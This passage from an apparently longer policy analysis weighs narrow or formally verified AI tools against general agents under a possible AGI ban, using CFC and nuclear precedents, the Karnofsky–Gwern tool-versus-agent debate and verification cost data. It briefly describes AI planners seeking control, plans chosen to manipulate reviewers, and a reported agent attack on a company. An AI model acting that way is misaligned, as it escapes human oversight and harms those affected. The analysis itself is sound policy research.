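The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a well-known case of a successful ban on a useful technology. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals that companies used in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and electronics cleaning. When the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, manufacturers already had pump sprays and cheap hydrocarbon propellants as substitutes.

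For most other uses, the limits came before the substitutes were ready. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, looked for alternatives in the 1970s but cut the work back around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argues in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the treaty set off the search for alternatives by convincing companies that CFC sales would fall. Edward Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), credits much of what followed to the treaty's expert panels, where engineers from industries that used CFCs worked out how to replace them. The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. By 1992, they had agreed to stop almost completely by 1996.

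So governments agreed to a partial limit when they had good reason to think substitutes were possible, and moved to a near-total ban as the substitutes arrived. This favours Aguirre's order of events, in which limits come first and lead companies to invest in smaller, more specialised systems. If a government waited for verified tools to win over customers before setting limits, companies might have little reason to perfect those tools.

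The comparison is too favorable to AI tools in other ways. Refrigerators with a different gas keep food just as cold, but a narrow tool such as a grid controller can't replace a general agent that also negotiates with suppliers. Inspectors can test a canister for CFCs, but testing an AI model may not show how it is used, since the same model may be an oracle in one company and part of an agent in another. And a country that cheated on CFCs gained only slightly cheaper refrigerators, whereas governments hope AGI will bring them military or economic dominance.

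### What happened with civilian nuclear power

Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, the United States and others would help countries with reactors, materials and training in return for a promise to use them peacefully. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made this exchange explicit. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and kept a right to civilian nuclear technology.

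India is the best-known failure. Canada supplied it with a research reactor in the 1950s, the United States supplied heavy water to run it, and India promised peaceful use. India then used the reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion.

Political scientists disagree about whether India was typical. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), a study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, found that countries that received this help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to get weapons, especially if they faced military threats. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) attributes the danger to sensitive assistance, such as plants that make weapons-grade material, and finds no similar effect from ordinary civilian help. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to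 Proliferation* (2017) argues that energy programmes make countries more able to build a bomb, but also make a secret weapons project easier to detect and sanctions more painful. Some countries probably sought civilian help because they already wanted weapons, so it is hard to tell whether the help caused the weapons programmes. The evidence doesn't support a confident claim that Atoms for Peace reduced proliferation overall.

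Miller's point about sanctions suggests that tools could also help enforce agreements. In the mid-1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. It gave up the purchase under American pressure, which included threats to withhold support it needed for its civilian reactors. A country that depends on foreign AI tools for its power grid and hospitals would have something similar to lose if it broke an agreement. This works only if the supplier can cut off the tools, which rules out freely copied software, including the open-source tools Dalrymple wants for other reasons.

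Kroenig's distinction also applies to AI. Sharing a verified grid controller would do very little to help another country build a general agent, while sharing a general predictor could help a great deal. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has compared his own plan to Atoms for Peace, in a passage Tegmark quotes to argue against it. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies race ahead and then offer other countries the benefits of powerful AI in return for their support. Tegmark would instead keep AGI off the market everywhere and let countries prosper with tools.

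The nuclear comparison fails because electricity companies had no use for bombs, so a ban on bombs did not hurt their business. General agents would do much of the same paid work as the tools, and possibly more, so every company that obeyed a ban on agents would notice what it was missing. Enforcement also differs, because inspectors can weigh uranium but have no comparable way to account for every copy of an AI model.

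### Whether enforcement makes the tools unnecessary

A sceptic can accept all the benefits of tools and still object that a limit needs enforcement whether or not tools exist. In the £100 billion example, tools reduce what the country loses under a ban to £30 billion, but they don't reduce the gain to a company that secretly runs an agent while its rivals obey the law. That gain could be large because the rivals are obeying it. Governments that can catch such a company can enforce a ban without tools, and better tools won't stop the company if governments can't catch it.

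CFCs give the objection some support. Atmospheric scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had been rising since about 2012, although the treaty had supposedly ended its production by 2010. In 2019 another team traced much of the increase to eastern China. Some producers still found it worthwhile to cheat even though substitutes had been on sale for years. Emissions fell again after the scientists exposed the problem and the Chinese authorities acted.

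Aguirre replies that enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, but that political and social will is lacking. Tools could help to build that will by reducing what people have to give up, but Aguirre expects most of it to come from people realising how dangerous AGI is. Events in 2026 fit that expectation. Miotti links the new interest in a ban to an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company and to the resignation of an Anthropic engineer who warned of extinction, and doesn't mention any success by narrow tools. He also thinks a national ban would need an international policy to deter other countries from building superintelligence, which no tool can replace.

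Fear may be enough to pass a ban on general agents, but a country gives up their benefits every year the ban lasts, including years when nothing frightening happens. Tools could matter most in sustaining the ban, by providing some of those benefits. CFC substitutes played a similar role after 1987, when they allowed governments to tighten the Montreal Protocol. But tools could also make a ban harder to enforce. Aguirre expects a tool industry to need huge amounts of specialised hardware even under his caps, and a company could hide an unlawful training run in a lawful data centre full of AI chips, so chip controls would have to distinguish unlawful training from lawful use.

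## The case that general agents will be more useful than tools

A ban on general agents gives up little only if tools can do most of what the agents would do. The argument that they can't grew out of a dispute in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute. The Institute wanted to work out how to give a superhuman AI goals that matched human values. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that such an AI might not need goals at all. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one to the driver, who decides whether to take it.

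Karnofsky described planning software as working in two steps. The software first calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains it to a person, along with its likely results and the alternatives. He thought programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all existing software, and that an AGI built to stop at the explanation would be "extraordinarily useful" and far safer than an agent.

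A tool in Karnofsky's sense is an adviser, and it can be completely general. A grid controller that sends orders to power stations would be an agent in his scheme, even though it does only one job. Most of the later debate is about advisers, so its conclusions may not apply to controllers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that most software acts without human approval. A computer reallocates its memory without waiting for the user to press a button, and a car's stability control acts before the driver could read a suggestion. Factory robots and high-frequency trading programs also act directly. Asking a person is worthwhile only when the benefits of their advice outweigh the drawbacks of asking, and Yudkowsky thought they usually don't.

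He also doubted that people could check the advice of a very capable system. If a chess program recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a search through billions of move sequences. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, biologists may have to make and test the protein to confirm that it folds as predicted. Telling the system to produce only understandable plans creates a new danger, because it may choose explanations for their effect on the reader.

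According to *Tools want to become agents*, a short LessWrong post, a powerful planner's best plan will often be to put the planner in charge, since it is the most capable resource its owner has. This is a problem for a planner that can propose anything, but Google Maps can only produce routes, and a controller that only outputs generator settings cannot express such a plan.

Karnofsky himself later became less confident that the tool approach was feasible, though he still saw potential in it. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, written in 2016 for the funder Open Philanthropy, he accepted that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning had also made software harder to inspect than he had expected.

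### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be both more commercially successful and more intelligent than AIs that only advise. The commercial argument starts from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it improves. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a decision takes, improving everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. A trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, which is too slow to compete with rivals that trade in microseconds.

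As software gets faster, removing the person who approves its results speeds up decisions by a larger factor. Suppose a decision takes 60 minutes, 30 for the software and 30 for the person. Removing the person makes the decision twice as fast. If the software becomes ten times faster, the decision takes 33 minutes with the person and three without, so removing the person makes it 11 times as fast.

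People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players use computers during the game, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the computer suggested. According to Gwern, by around 2007 players increasingly lost because of human errors, such as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern also points out that human error causes most airline accidents, but this is weaker evidence because accident figures leave out the flights where a pilot corrected the autopilot.

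Advice is often a substitute for what people want, as when someone asks for directions because they want to get somewhere. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a user would watch next, then switched to a system that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. Gwern quotes the lead researcher as calling this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop people from adopting agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

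Drexler (2019) replies in *Reframing Superintelligence* that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Amdahl's law supports him. If managers take two days to choose next year's suppliers, handing that decision to AI would save at most two days a year.

In *Comments on CAIS*, a response to Drexler, Richard Ngo (2019) worries about efficiency more broadly. He argues that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep the executive and may give the AI an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. The AI would first have to be reliably better at decisions whose results take years to appear, and a company would struggle to find out whether it was.

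### What an agent adds to a supply chain

Suppose a chain of shops has ordered 10,000 electric fans from a factory for next month and earns £10 on each one it sells. On Monday, forecasters predict a heatwave that will raise demand to 14,000. The contract lets the chain increase its order to 12,000 if it asks on Monday, but only to 11,000 if it asks on Thursday.

A forecasting tool reports the new demand on Monday. The buying manager reads the report on Thursday and raises the order to 11,000, and the chain earns £110,000. A narrow controller with permission to place orders under the contract orders 12,000 on Monday, and the chain earns £120,000. A general agent does the same and also writes to the factory, offering £4 more per fan for another 2,000. The factory agrees to run a night shift, and the chain earns £132,000.

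The agent earns £22,000 more than the forecaster, but £10,000 of that comes from acting on time, which the controller does too. The other £12,000 comes from changing the contract, which creates an option that wasn't there before. The controller treats the contract as part of its world model and finds the best order that the contract allows.

The manager could have called the factory herself, so the chain should compare the agent with a controller and a manager together. An hour of her time costs far less than £12,000. But suppose the chain sells 5,000 products and could gain £50 a month by renegotiating each one. Those deals are worth £250,000 a month in total, but no single deal justifies £80 of a manager's time. An agent adds most where there is a lot of small, varied work that no tool is designed to do and that isn't worth a person's time.

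An agent can also make expensive mistakes. It might promise the factory all of next year's orders in return for the night shift. If the chance of a £1 million mistake is 1% a month, the expected loss is £10,000 a month, which offsets most of the £12,000. The chain could forbid some promises in advance, but specifying which promises are acceptable is much harder than setting a maximum order.

### Whether agents also become more intelligent

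Gwern's more distinctive claim is that agents will be better even at giving advice, because a system that chooses what to examine learns more from the same effort. Suppose a laboratory wants to know the temperature, somewhere between 0°C and 100°C, above which an enzyme stops working. Finding it to within a degree takes on the order of 100 tests at random temperatures, but only seven if each test splits the remaining range in half. Finding it to within a tenth of a degree takes about 1,000 tests with the first method and ten with the second. The number of tests grows in proportion to 1/ε for random choices and to log(1/ε) for good ones, where ε is the error. Gwern takes this result from a survey of active learning and notes that it describes a toy problem.

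AI developers use the same principle at several levels. A model can give more weight to some parts of its input and spend more computation on hard cases. Training software can select the most informative examples, and automated searches can improve the model's design. Reinforcement learning also lets a system reach situations missing from existing data. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, then became superhuman by playing against itself. A robot arm would learn little about gripping from a record of random movements, because hardly any would end in a successful grip.

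Gwern counts all of these choices as actions, which makes almost every modern AI system partly an agent. A translation model that gives more weight to some words than to others is acting in this sense, but its only effect on the world is a translation. Much of the evidence therefore supports using reinforcement learning to build a product, but doesn't support letting the finished product send emails or sign contracts.

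Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only give advice, so it can match any adviser and sometimes do better. As Gwern says, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but a buyer chooses between actual products, and the agent's extra freedom may make it harder to train and test.

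The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents are useful but disagrees about where their intelligence comes from. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), he compares a language model to a forklift, which lets an ordinary person lift more than a champion weightlifter. The model supplies intelligence for goals that its user sets. In the comments on the post, he estimates that developers spend 99.9% of the computation for a system like GPT-3.5 on training it to predict the next piece of text. A small amount of further training turns it into a chatbot or an agent. He argues that trillions of training steps would be impossible if the model had to act and wait for a reward each time.

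Barak's argument weakens the claim that a system must act in the world to become intelligent. But his figure describes the models of 2023 and measures computation rather than usefulness. The last 0.1% of computation may be what makes the system worth buying. That share could also grow. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers who run short of good data may train their models on data the models generate by acting in simulations and in the real world, as AlphaGo did.

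The forklift is also a general model, so, like Bengio's predictor, it would be little evidence that customers would accept narrow tools. A predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. One commenter on Barak's post pointed to AutoGPT, a program that does this with a language model by repeatedly prompting it for the next step, and added that competition encourages people to do this.

### Whether buyers can hold back

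Gwern concludes that if agents are both faster and more intelligent than tools, a world that relies on tools is unstable, because people who use agents will outcompete people who don't. How quickly this would happen depends on whether agents spread because the firms using them grow faster or because other firms imitate them. If firms with agents started with 1% of a market and grew by 20% a year while the others grew by 10%, they would need about 53 years to reach half the market. Imitation works much faster, since a rival that notices the difference can buy an agent within weeks.

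*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that AI developers build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them, and that longer tasks require a system to take more initiative. Its evidence of demand is mostly announcements by OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, which show what companies hope to sell rather than what customers have chosen.

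Gwern's argument that restraint is unstable also depends on agents being better after all their costs. In the fan example, a 1% monthly risk of a £1 million mistake would leave the agent's owner only £2,000 ahead, on average, of a rival with a controller. At 2%, the rival would be ahead. Aguirre's strict liability could therefore make restraint stable in some markets without a ban. But it works only if the companies that cause accidents pay for them, and a company can't fully pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

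### One model for many jobs

One reason to make agents general, as well as able to act, is that work is so varied. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Gwern reprints, Nick Bostrom argues that it isn't feasible to create special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy. He adds that even if it were, some of the tasks would change before the software was finished.

Another reason is cost. Suppose a general model costs £1 billion to train and £20,000 to adapt to each task, while a separate narrow model for each task costs £500,000 to build. The general model becomes cheaper overall once it covers about 2,100 tasks. After a developer has paid the £1 billion, each further task costs £20,000 instead of £500,000.

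Narrow models are often cheaper to run, but that advantage may shrink. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. If a general model costs £1 per decision today and a narrow one 1p, at that rate they would cost about 1.6p and 0.02p in three years. For a decision worth hundreds of pounds, the difference would hardly matter. Genewein and colleagues caution that more advanced models may need much more computation, which would offset some of the saving.

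Drexler had a different picture of general AI, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. Many AI systems would each perform a bounded task, and some would develop new services. A company that needed something new would request a new service instead of buying one agent that could learn to do anything. In a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in AGI. Agents would be one kind of product among many. His model answers Bostrom's objection about variety, because AI would write most of the special-purpose software.

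*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The post's author had the impression from the report that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. Drexler later extended his framework to language models in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, and still described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

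Drexler's case for bounded services is compatible with foundation models. He already argued in his 2019 report that a system can have broad knowledge and a narrow task, as a translator does. A developer can adapt a general model to produce a fan-ordering controller, sell only the controller, and spread the training cost just as widely. The economics of foundation models therefore favour general models much more clearly than general agents.

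Ngo argues that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his response to Drexler, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He doubts that separate services for understanding ideas and writing essays could do this as well, especially if people had to specify how the services fit together. If many services need the same abilities, it may also be more efficient to merge them. He says more powerful services are easier to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent, but harder to make safe individually.

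Suppose a retail chain has an ordering controller proven to request at most 12,000 fans, and a warehouse controller proven never to block a fire exit as long as no more than 13,000 arrive. The controller's orders stay within the warehouse's limit, but if someone negotiates an order for 14,000, the warehouse proof no longer applies. The chain must then rent more space, stagger the deliveries or prove the warehouse controller safe for a larger stock. A general agent could notice the conflict and arrange the deliveries. With separate tools, the chain needs either a person or another system to coordinate them. Ngo argues that such a system would need a broad understanding of the world and might itself be dangerous.

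### Controllers that act without asking

Yudkowsky's examples of software that acts without permission, such as stability control and factory robots, are all narrow. Most of Gwern's examples are narrow too. Trading programs, chess engines, AlphaGo and YouTube's recommendation system each do one kind of work. Both sets of examples are good evidence that companies will let software act, but weak evidence that the software has to be general.

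The argument about delay therefore counts against advisers but in favor of verified controllers. If a company has a person approve actions to catch certain errors, it has less reason to do so once a proof rules those errors out. A verified controller could then act immediately, while an unverified system would still have to wait for approval.

Gwern's argument about learning counts somewhat against verified controllers, mainly after they go into service. Before then, developers can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator, choose the hardest cases for it to practise on, and then freeze its design and prove it safe. An agent in service could raise the price of fans in three shops for a week to see how demand responds, then change its strategy. A controller could run that experiment only if its specification allowed it. If the result led to a change in the controller, the developers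 would need a new proof or a gatekeeper. These limits should matter little on a power grid, where the physics stays the same, but they could be a serious handicap in fashion retail.

General agents have as much of an advantage over verified controllers as over tools that only advise, because a controller can act only within its specification. To replace an agent with a controller, the chain would have to specify what makes a deal good as well as what makes an order safe, and then write another specification the next time an unfamiliar problem came up.

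But an agent can do this work using the controller as a tool instead of replacing it. The chain's agent could renegotiate the contract and leave the daily orders to the verified controller, whose limits would protect the chain from some of the agent's mistakes. The chain would then buy both, and a better controller would make the agent safer to use.

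## What it costs to prove an AI tool safe

A company can buy a verified controller, with or without an agent, only if someone can build one at a price the company will pay. Verifying a controller involves four costs: writing the specification, building the world model and checking it against measurements, finding the proof, and repeating some of this work whenever the company connects a new wind farm or retrains the controller.

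The best published figures come from ordinary software. Its world model is comparatively simple because a program's environment is mostly a processor that works as its manual describes.

### Ordinary software

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. It has about 8,700 lines of code in the language C. In 2009 its developers finished a proof that this code behaves as its specification describes. According to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind seL4, the design, documentation, programming and proof took about 25 person-years. That included new research and tools, and the group thought it could do the job again in under ten.

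Gernot Heiser, one of the group's leaders, writes in microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) that seL4 cost less than $400 per line, or at most about $3.5 million, excluding the one-off tools. That was only two to three times the cost of a similar kernel without a proof. Conventional high-level security certification relies more on testing and inspection. Trustworthy Systems says that certifying seL4 this way would have cost $8.7 million, at the industry's rule of thumb of $1,000 per line, and given less assurance.

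These figures can't simply be scaled up to larger systems. In 2015, Daniel Matichuk and colleagues studied the seL4 proofs and several others and found that proof length grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement being proved, so a statement twice as large needs a proof about four times as long. Even at a flat $400 per line, a proof for an operating system with 30 million lines would cost $12 billion.

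Researchers often measure progress by the number of lines of proof needed for each line of code. Heiser questions this ratio in *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (microkerneldude, 2025), using a table from a recent paper that seems to show a three- to fourfold improvement since seL4. The table mixes proofs people wrote by hand with proofs automatic solvers found. A line of proof can take an expert an afternoon or a solver a millisecond, so the ratio is a poor guide to the work a proof takes.

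The effort needed to re-verify seL4 after a change depended on which of the proof's assumptions the change broke. The team reported that one new system call, which bundled several existing ones, took a day to write, and updating the proof took less than a week. Another change, to how programs reply to each other's messages, affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions used throughout the proof. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

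CompCert is a compiler that translates C into machine code and comes with a proof that the translation preserves what the program does. Its main author, Xavier Leroy, reported in 2009 that it had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq. The compiler made up 14% of those lines and the correctness proof 76%. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with random programs and found hundreds of bugs. After about six processor-years of testing CompCert, they had found no case where its verified core produced wrong code.

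DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether such software could withstand attack. In its HACMS programme, which began in 2012, engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter. On the helicopter, seL4 kept critical functions separate from everything else. In one test, attackers started with full control of an unverified part of the helicopter's computer, but they couldn't break out of it or disturb the flight.

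The HACMS engineers concentrated their proofs on the parts of the helicopter's code that restricted what the rest could do, instead of proving every line. This approach is promising for AI tools too, since a small verified program can limit what a large unverified network does. But HACMS tested security against hackers. A helicopter that is secure against hackers can still fly into a hill, and proving that it won't requires a model of both the helicopter and the terrain.

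### How a proof about a neural controller works

Suppose a small neural network controls a battery on a power grid. Let x be the difference between the grid's frequency and 50 hertz, so that the grid is unsafe if x goes above 0.5 or below −0.5. At each step, the network changes the frequency by

u = −½ max(0, x) + ½ max(0, −x).

Each "max" is one artificial neuron, which passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. Together, the two neurons undo half of any deviation. In the world model, the next deviation is

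x′ = x + u + d,

where d is the effect of changing demand and always lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

A barrier certificate is a boundary that the system provably cannot cross. Here the boundary can be ±0.4, which corresponds to the function B(x) = |x| − 0.4. The verifier has to establish three facts:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every state in which the grid may start.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every permitted d.

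If all three hold, a grid that starts inside the boundary stays inside it forever. A barrier shows only that the grid never reaches an unsafe state, whereas a Lyapunov function shows that it returns towards balance.

The third fact is the hardest to prove. Since demand can add 0.1, the verifier must show that x + u stays between −0.3 and 0.3 whenever x is between −0.4 and 0.4. A crude method calculates the range of each quantity separately. It finds that u lies between −0.2 and 0.2, adds the two ranges, and concludes only that x + u lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The controller is safe, but this method can't prove it because it ignores that u is negative when x is positive.

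The verifier can split the range of x into pieces. When x is between 0.2 and 0.4, u is between −0.2 and −0.1, so x + u is between 0 and 0.3. When x is between 0 and 0.2, x + u is between −0.1 and 0.2. Negative values of x work the same way, so four pieces complete the proof.

Cutting the state space into pieces takes much more computation as the number of variables grows. If each variable needs four pieces, a system with six variables needs 4⁶, or 4,096, and one with 20 needs about a trillion. The number of cases also grows with the size of the network, because each neuron whose input might be positive or negative creates two cases. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

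Modern verifiers avoid most of these cases by tracking how quantities depend on each other. In the example, when x is positive, the verifier can calculate that x + u equals x/2, which settles that side without further cuts. It divides the problem only where its bounds are too loose. This often works very well, but the worst case is still exponential.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

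*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compares 13 verifiers on shared problems. For each problem, a verifier must prove that a network has a given property, or find an input that violates it, within a time limit. One old set of 186 problems uses networks of 300 neurons that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These problems originally took between seconds and days to solve, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all of them with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

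The largest network entered has 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In another set of problems, networks with up to 68 million parameters generate pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The two best verifiers settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in eight and finding a counterexample in 12. These networks have only five inputs, which makes their size less of an obstacle. For comparison, GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

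Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. One set of 60 problems uses image classifiers that researchers had trained to be easy to verify, and the best verifier solved only 38. That training also made the classifiers less accurate. For one type, with a small permitted change to each pixel, accuracy on ordinary images was about 84%, and verifiers could prove for 66% of images that no such change would alter the right answer. With a permitted change four times as large, those figures fell to 57% and 35%.

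Most of the competition's properties only relate a network's inputs to its outputs. Two sets of problems use tiny networks but involve certificates for control systems, which are closer to what a verified tool needs. One uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters to control systems with two to six state variables, and three verifiers solved all 12 problems. The other has 275 parameters and concerns a drone that moves in two dimensions. Two verifiers solved all 80 of its problems, but the others proved none of its properties. The drone's world model is a small neural network trained to imitate the physics, so a proof applies to the imitation, and somebody still has to show that the imitation is accurate.

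The verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-place verifier and one from the winner. They would eventually like verifiers to produce a proof that another program can check, but the competition doesn't yet require this, so a positive result from it doesn't provide the machine-checkable proof that defines a verified tool. Verifiers also often reason about exact numbers, while a processor rounds at every step, so a property that barely holds in exact arithmetic can fail on the machine.

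### Guarantees for power grids

Grid operators must work out how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading lines or letting voltages stray, a problem called optimal power flow. A neural network can learn to predict the answer thousands of times faster than the usual software, but it may occasionally be badly wrong. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) produced the first provable bounds on the size of these errors, for grids with up to 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The worst error these bounds allowed could be ten times larger than any found by ordinary testing.

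Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues extended this to 793 buses and the full alternating-current equations in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025). To bound the worst violation of a limit, their program uses a verifier to check whether the violation can exceed some value. If the verifier proves that it can't, the program tries a lower value and keeps narrowing the range until time runs out. They also ran a fast, rough version of the verifier during training, so that the network learned to keep its worst-case violations small.

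The table shows their results for networks that predict the voltage at every bus, over every combination of demands between 60% and 100% of the normal level. Voltages are given as multiples of the normal voltage. In each pair, the first number comes from ordinary training and the second from training with the verifier.

| Buses | Worst voltage violation | Cost optimality | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
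| 57 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 97.2% → 97.2% | 12% |
| 118 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 99.9% → 98.8% | 14% |
| 300 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 97.8% → 95.8% | 34% |
| 793 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 97.4% → 98.8% | 42% |

The extra training takes little compute and reduces cost optimality by at most two percentage points. But on the largest grid, the average mismatch between the active power a bus needed and what the network's solution gave it rose from 10.5% to 15.1%.

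The guarantees are also still too weak. Grids normally keep voltages within 5% or 10% of the standard level, and a bound of 0.35 allows a further deviation of 35%. Giraud and colleagues say the bound may need to come down before operators can use such networks widely. The worst violation they found by testing the same network was 0.05, so the true worst case lies between 0.05 and 0.35. On the 57-bus grid, however, they proved that no line would ever exceed its limit.

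The results for ordinary training show that developers can't easily add a proof to a finished network, so a company that wants one may have to rebuild the product. A bound of 53 times the normal voltage is useless, and it mostly reflects how loose the verifier's estimates become on a network that wasn't trained with verification in mind.

Giraud and colleagues also treat each moment separately. They don't yet cover limits on how fast generators can change their output, and their guarantees don't show that a grid will stay stable from one minute to the next. Researchers can give weak guarantees for a single moment on a grid with hundreds of buses, or strong guarantees over time for a system with six variables, but the grid controller in the sales pitch needs strong guarantees over time on a large grid.

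### Checking each answer

A developer can check each answer before anyone uses it instead of proving anything about the whole neural network. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) does this for a simpler, linear version of the problem on a European test grid with 9,241 buses. One neural network outputs a schedule for the generators, and another outputs a set of prices from which simple arithmetic gives a lower limit on the cost of any schedule.

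Suppose the proposed schedule costs £1,005,000 and the prices imply that no schedule can cost less than £1,000,000. The proposal is then at most 0.5% too expensive, and the program can establish this without calculating the best schedule. If the operator accepts a gap of up to 1%, the program uses this proposal, but it would discard one with a larger gap and run a conventional solver instead. On large batches of problems, this method was up to 925 times faster than running the conventional solver on every problem, and no answer was more than 1% too expensive.

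The method uses a small check to accept or reject the networks' answers. This greatly reduces upkeep, because the check doesn't depend on how the networks reached those answers, so the operator can retrain both every night without a new proof. But the guarantee mainly concerns the schedule's cost. Klamkin and colleagues let lines exceed their limits in return for a large penalty, so a schedule can pass the check and still overload a line. The approach also needs a problem whose answers are easy to check and a fallback that is fast enough. A planner running thousands of simulations can wait for the slow cases, but a controller with half a second to prevent a blackout may not be able to.

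### What AI has made cheaper

In 2025 general language models became good at writing short verified programs. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Tegmark and colleagues, 2025) gave models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. Models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language whose checker fills in much of the proof, 44% in Verus, a similar system for Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof itself. On an older Dafny test that asked only for proofs, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

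Writing the specification is a separate skill. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 189 programming tasks described in ordinary language. In the paper's first version, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61% of tasks and a correct specification for 51%, but completed only 3.6% of the proofs on its first attempt. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the low proof rate is a poor guide to their current ability. A more lasting difference between proofs and specifications is that a proof checker can automatically reject a bad proof but can't detect that a specification omits something the customer cares about.

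AI can also help build the verification software. Two people used Anthropic's Claude Code over two months to build vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 problems, against 3,164 for the winner, which dozens of researchers had developed over several years. The competition listed no incorrect answers for vibecheck. This is good evidence that the tools will get cheaper, although vibecheck borrowed many of its methods from earlier verifiers, including the winner.

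Cheaper proofs reduce the total cost only in proportion to proof's share of it. Suppose a grid controller needs £200,000 for the specification, £600,000 for the world model, £1 million for the proof and £200,000 for re-verification, and half the re-verification cost is further proof search. If AI makes proof search ten times cheaper, the total falls from £2 million to about £1 million. Even if proof search were free, £900,000 would remain. This is Amdahl's law again, with the specification and the world model as the main steps that don't get cheaper.

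Unverified software is getting cheaper too. Ammann's rewrite of Dalrymple's programme document cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit by itself, which would take a person between two and 17 weeks. Suppose an ordinary system costs £1 million and a verified one £2.5 million, in line with Heiser's figures. If AI cuts the cost of coding by 90% and of verification by two-thirds, the ordinary system will cost £100,000 and the verified one £600,000. The extra cost of proof falls from £1.5 million to £500,000, but the verified system goes from costing two and a half times as much as the ordinary one to six times as much. Whether buyers care more about the difference or the ratio will depend on how much a failure would cost them.

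Ammann accepts that proof effort has historically scaled badly with system size, and the programme is betting that AI will change this. She also expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. AI can help by suggesting unusual cases or finding behaviour that the specification allows but the customer would hate. This should make auditing faster, but somebody who understands the grid still has to decide whether the list of cases is complete.

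### Whether the world model is right

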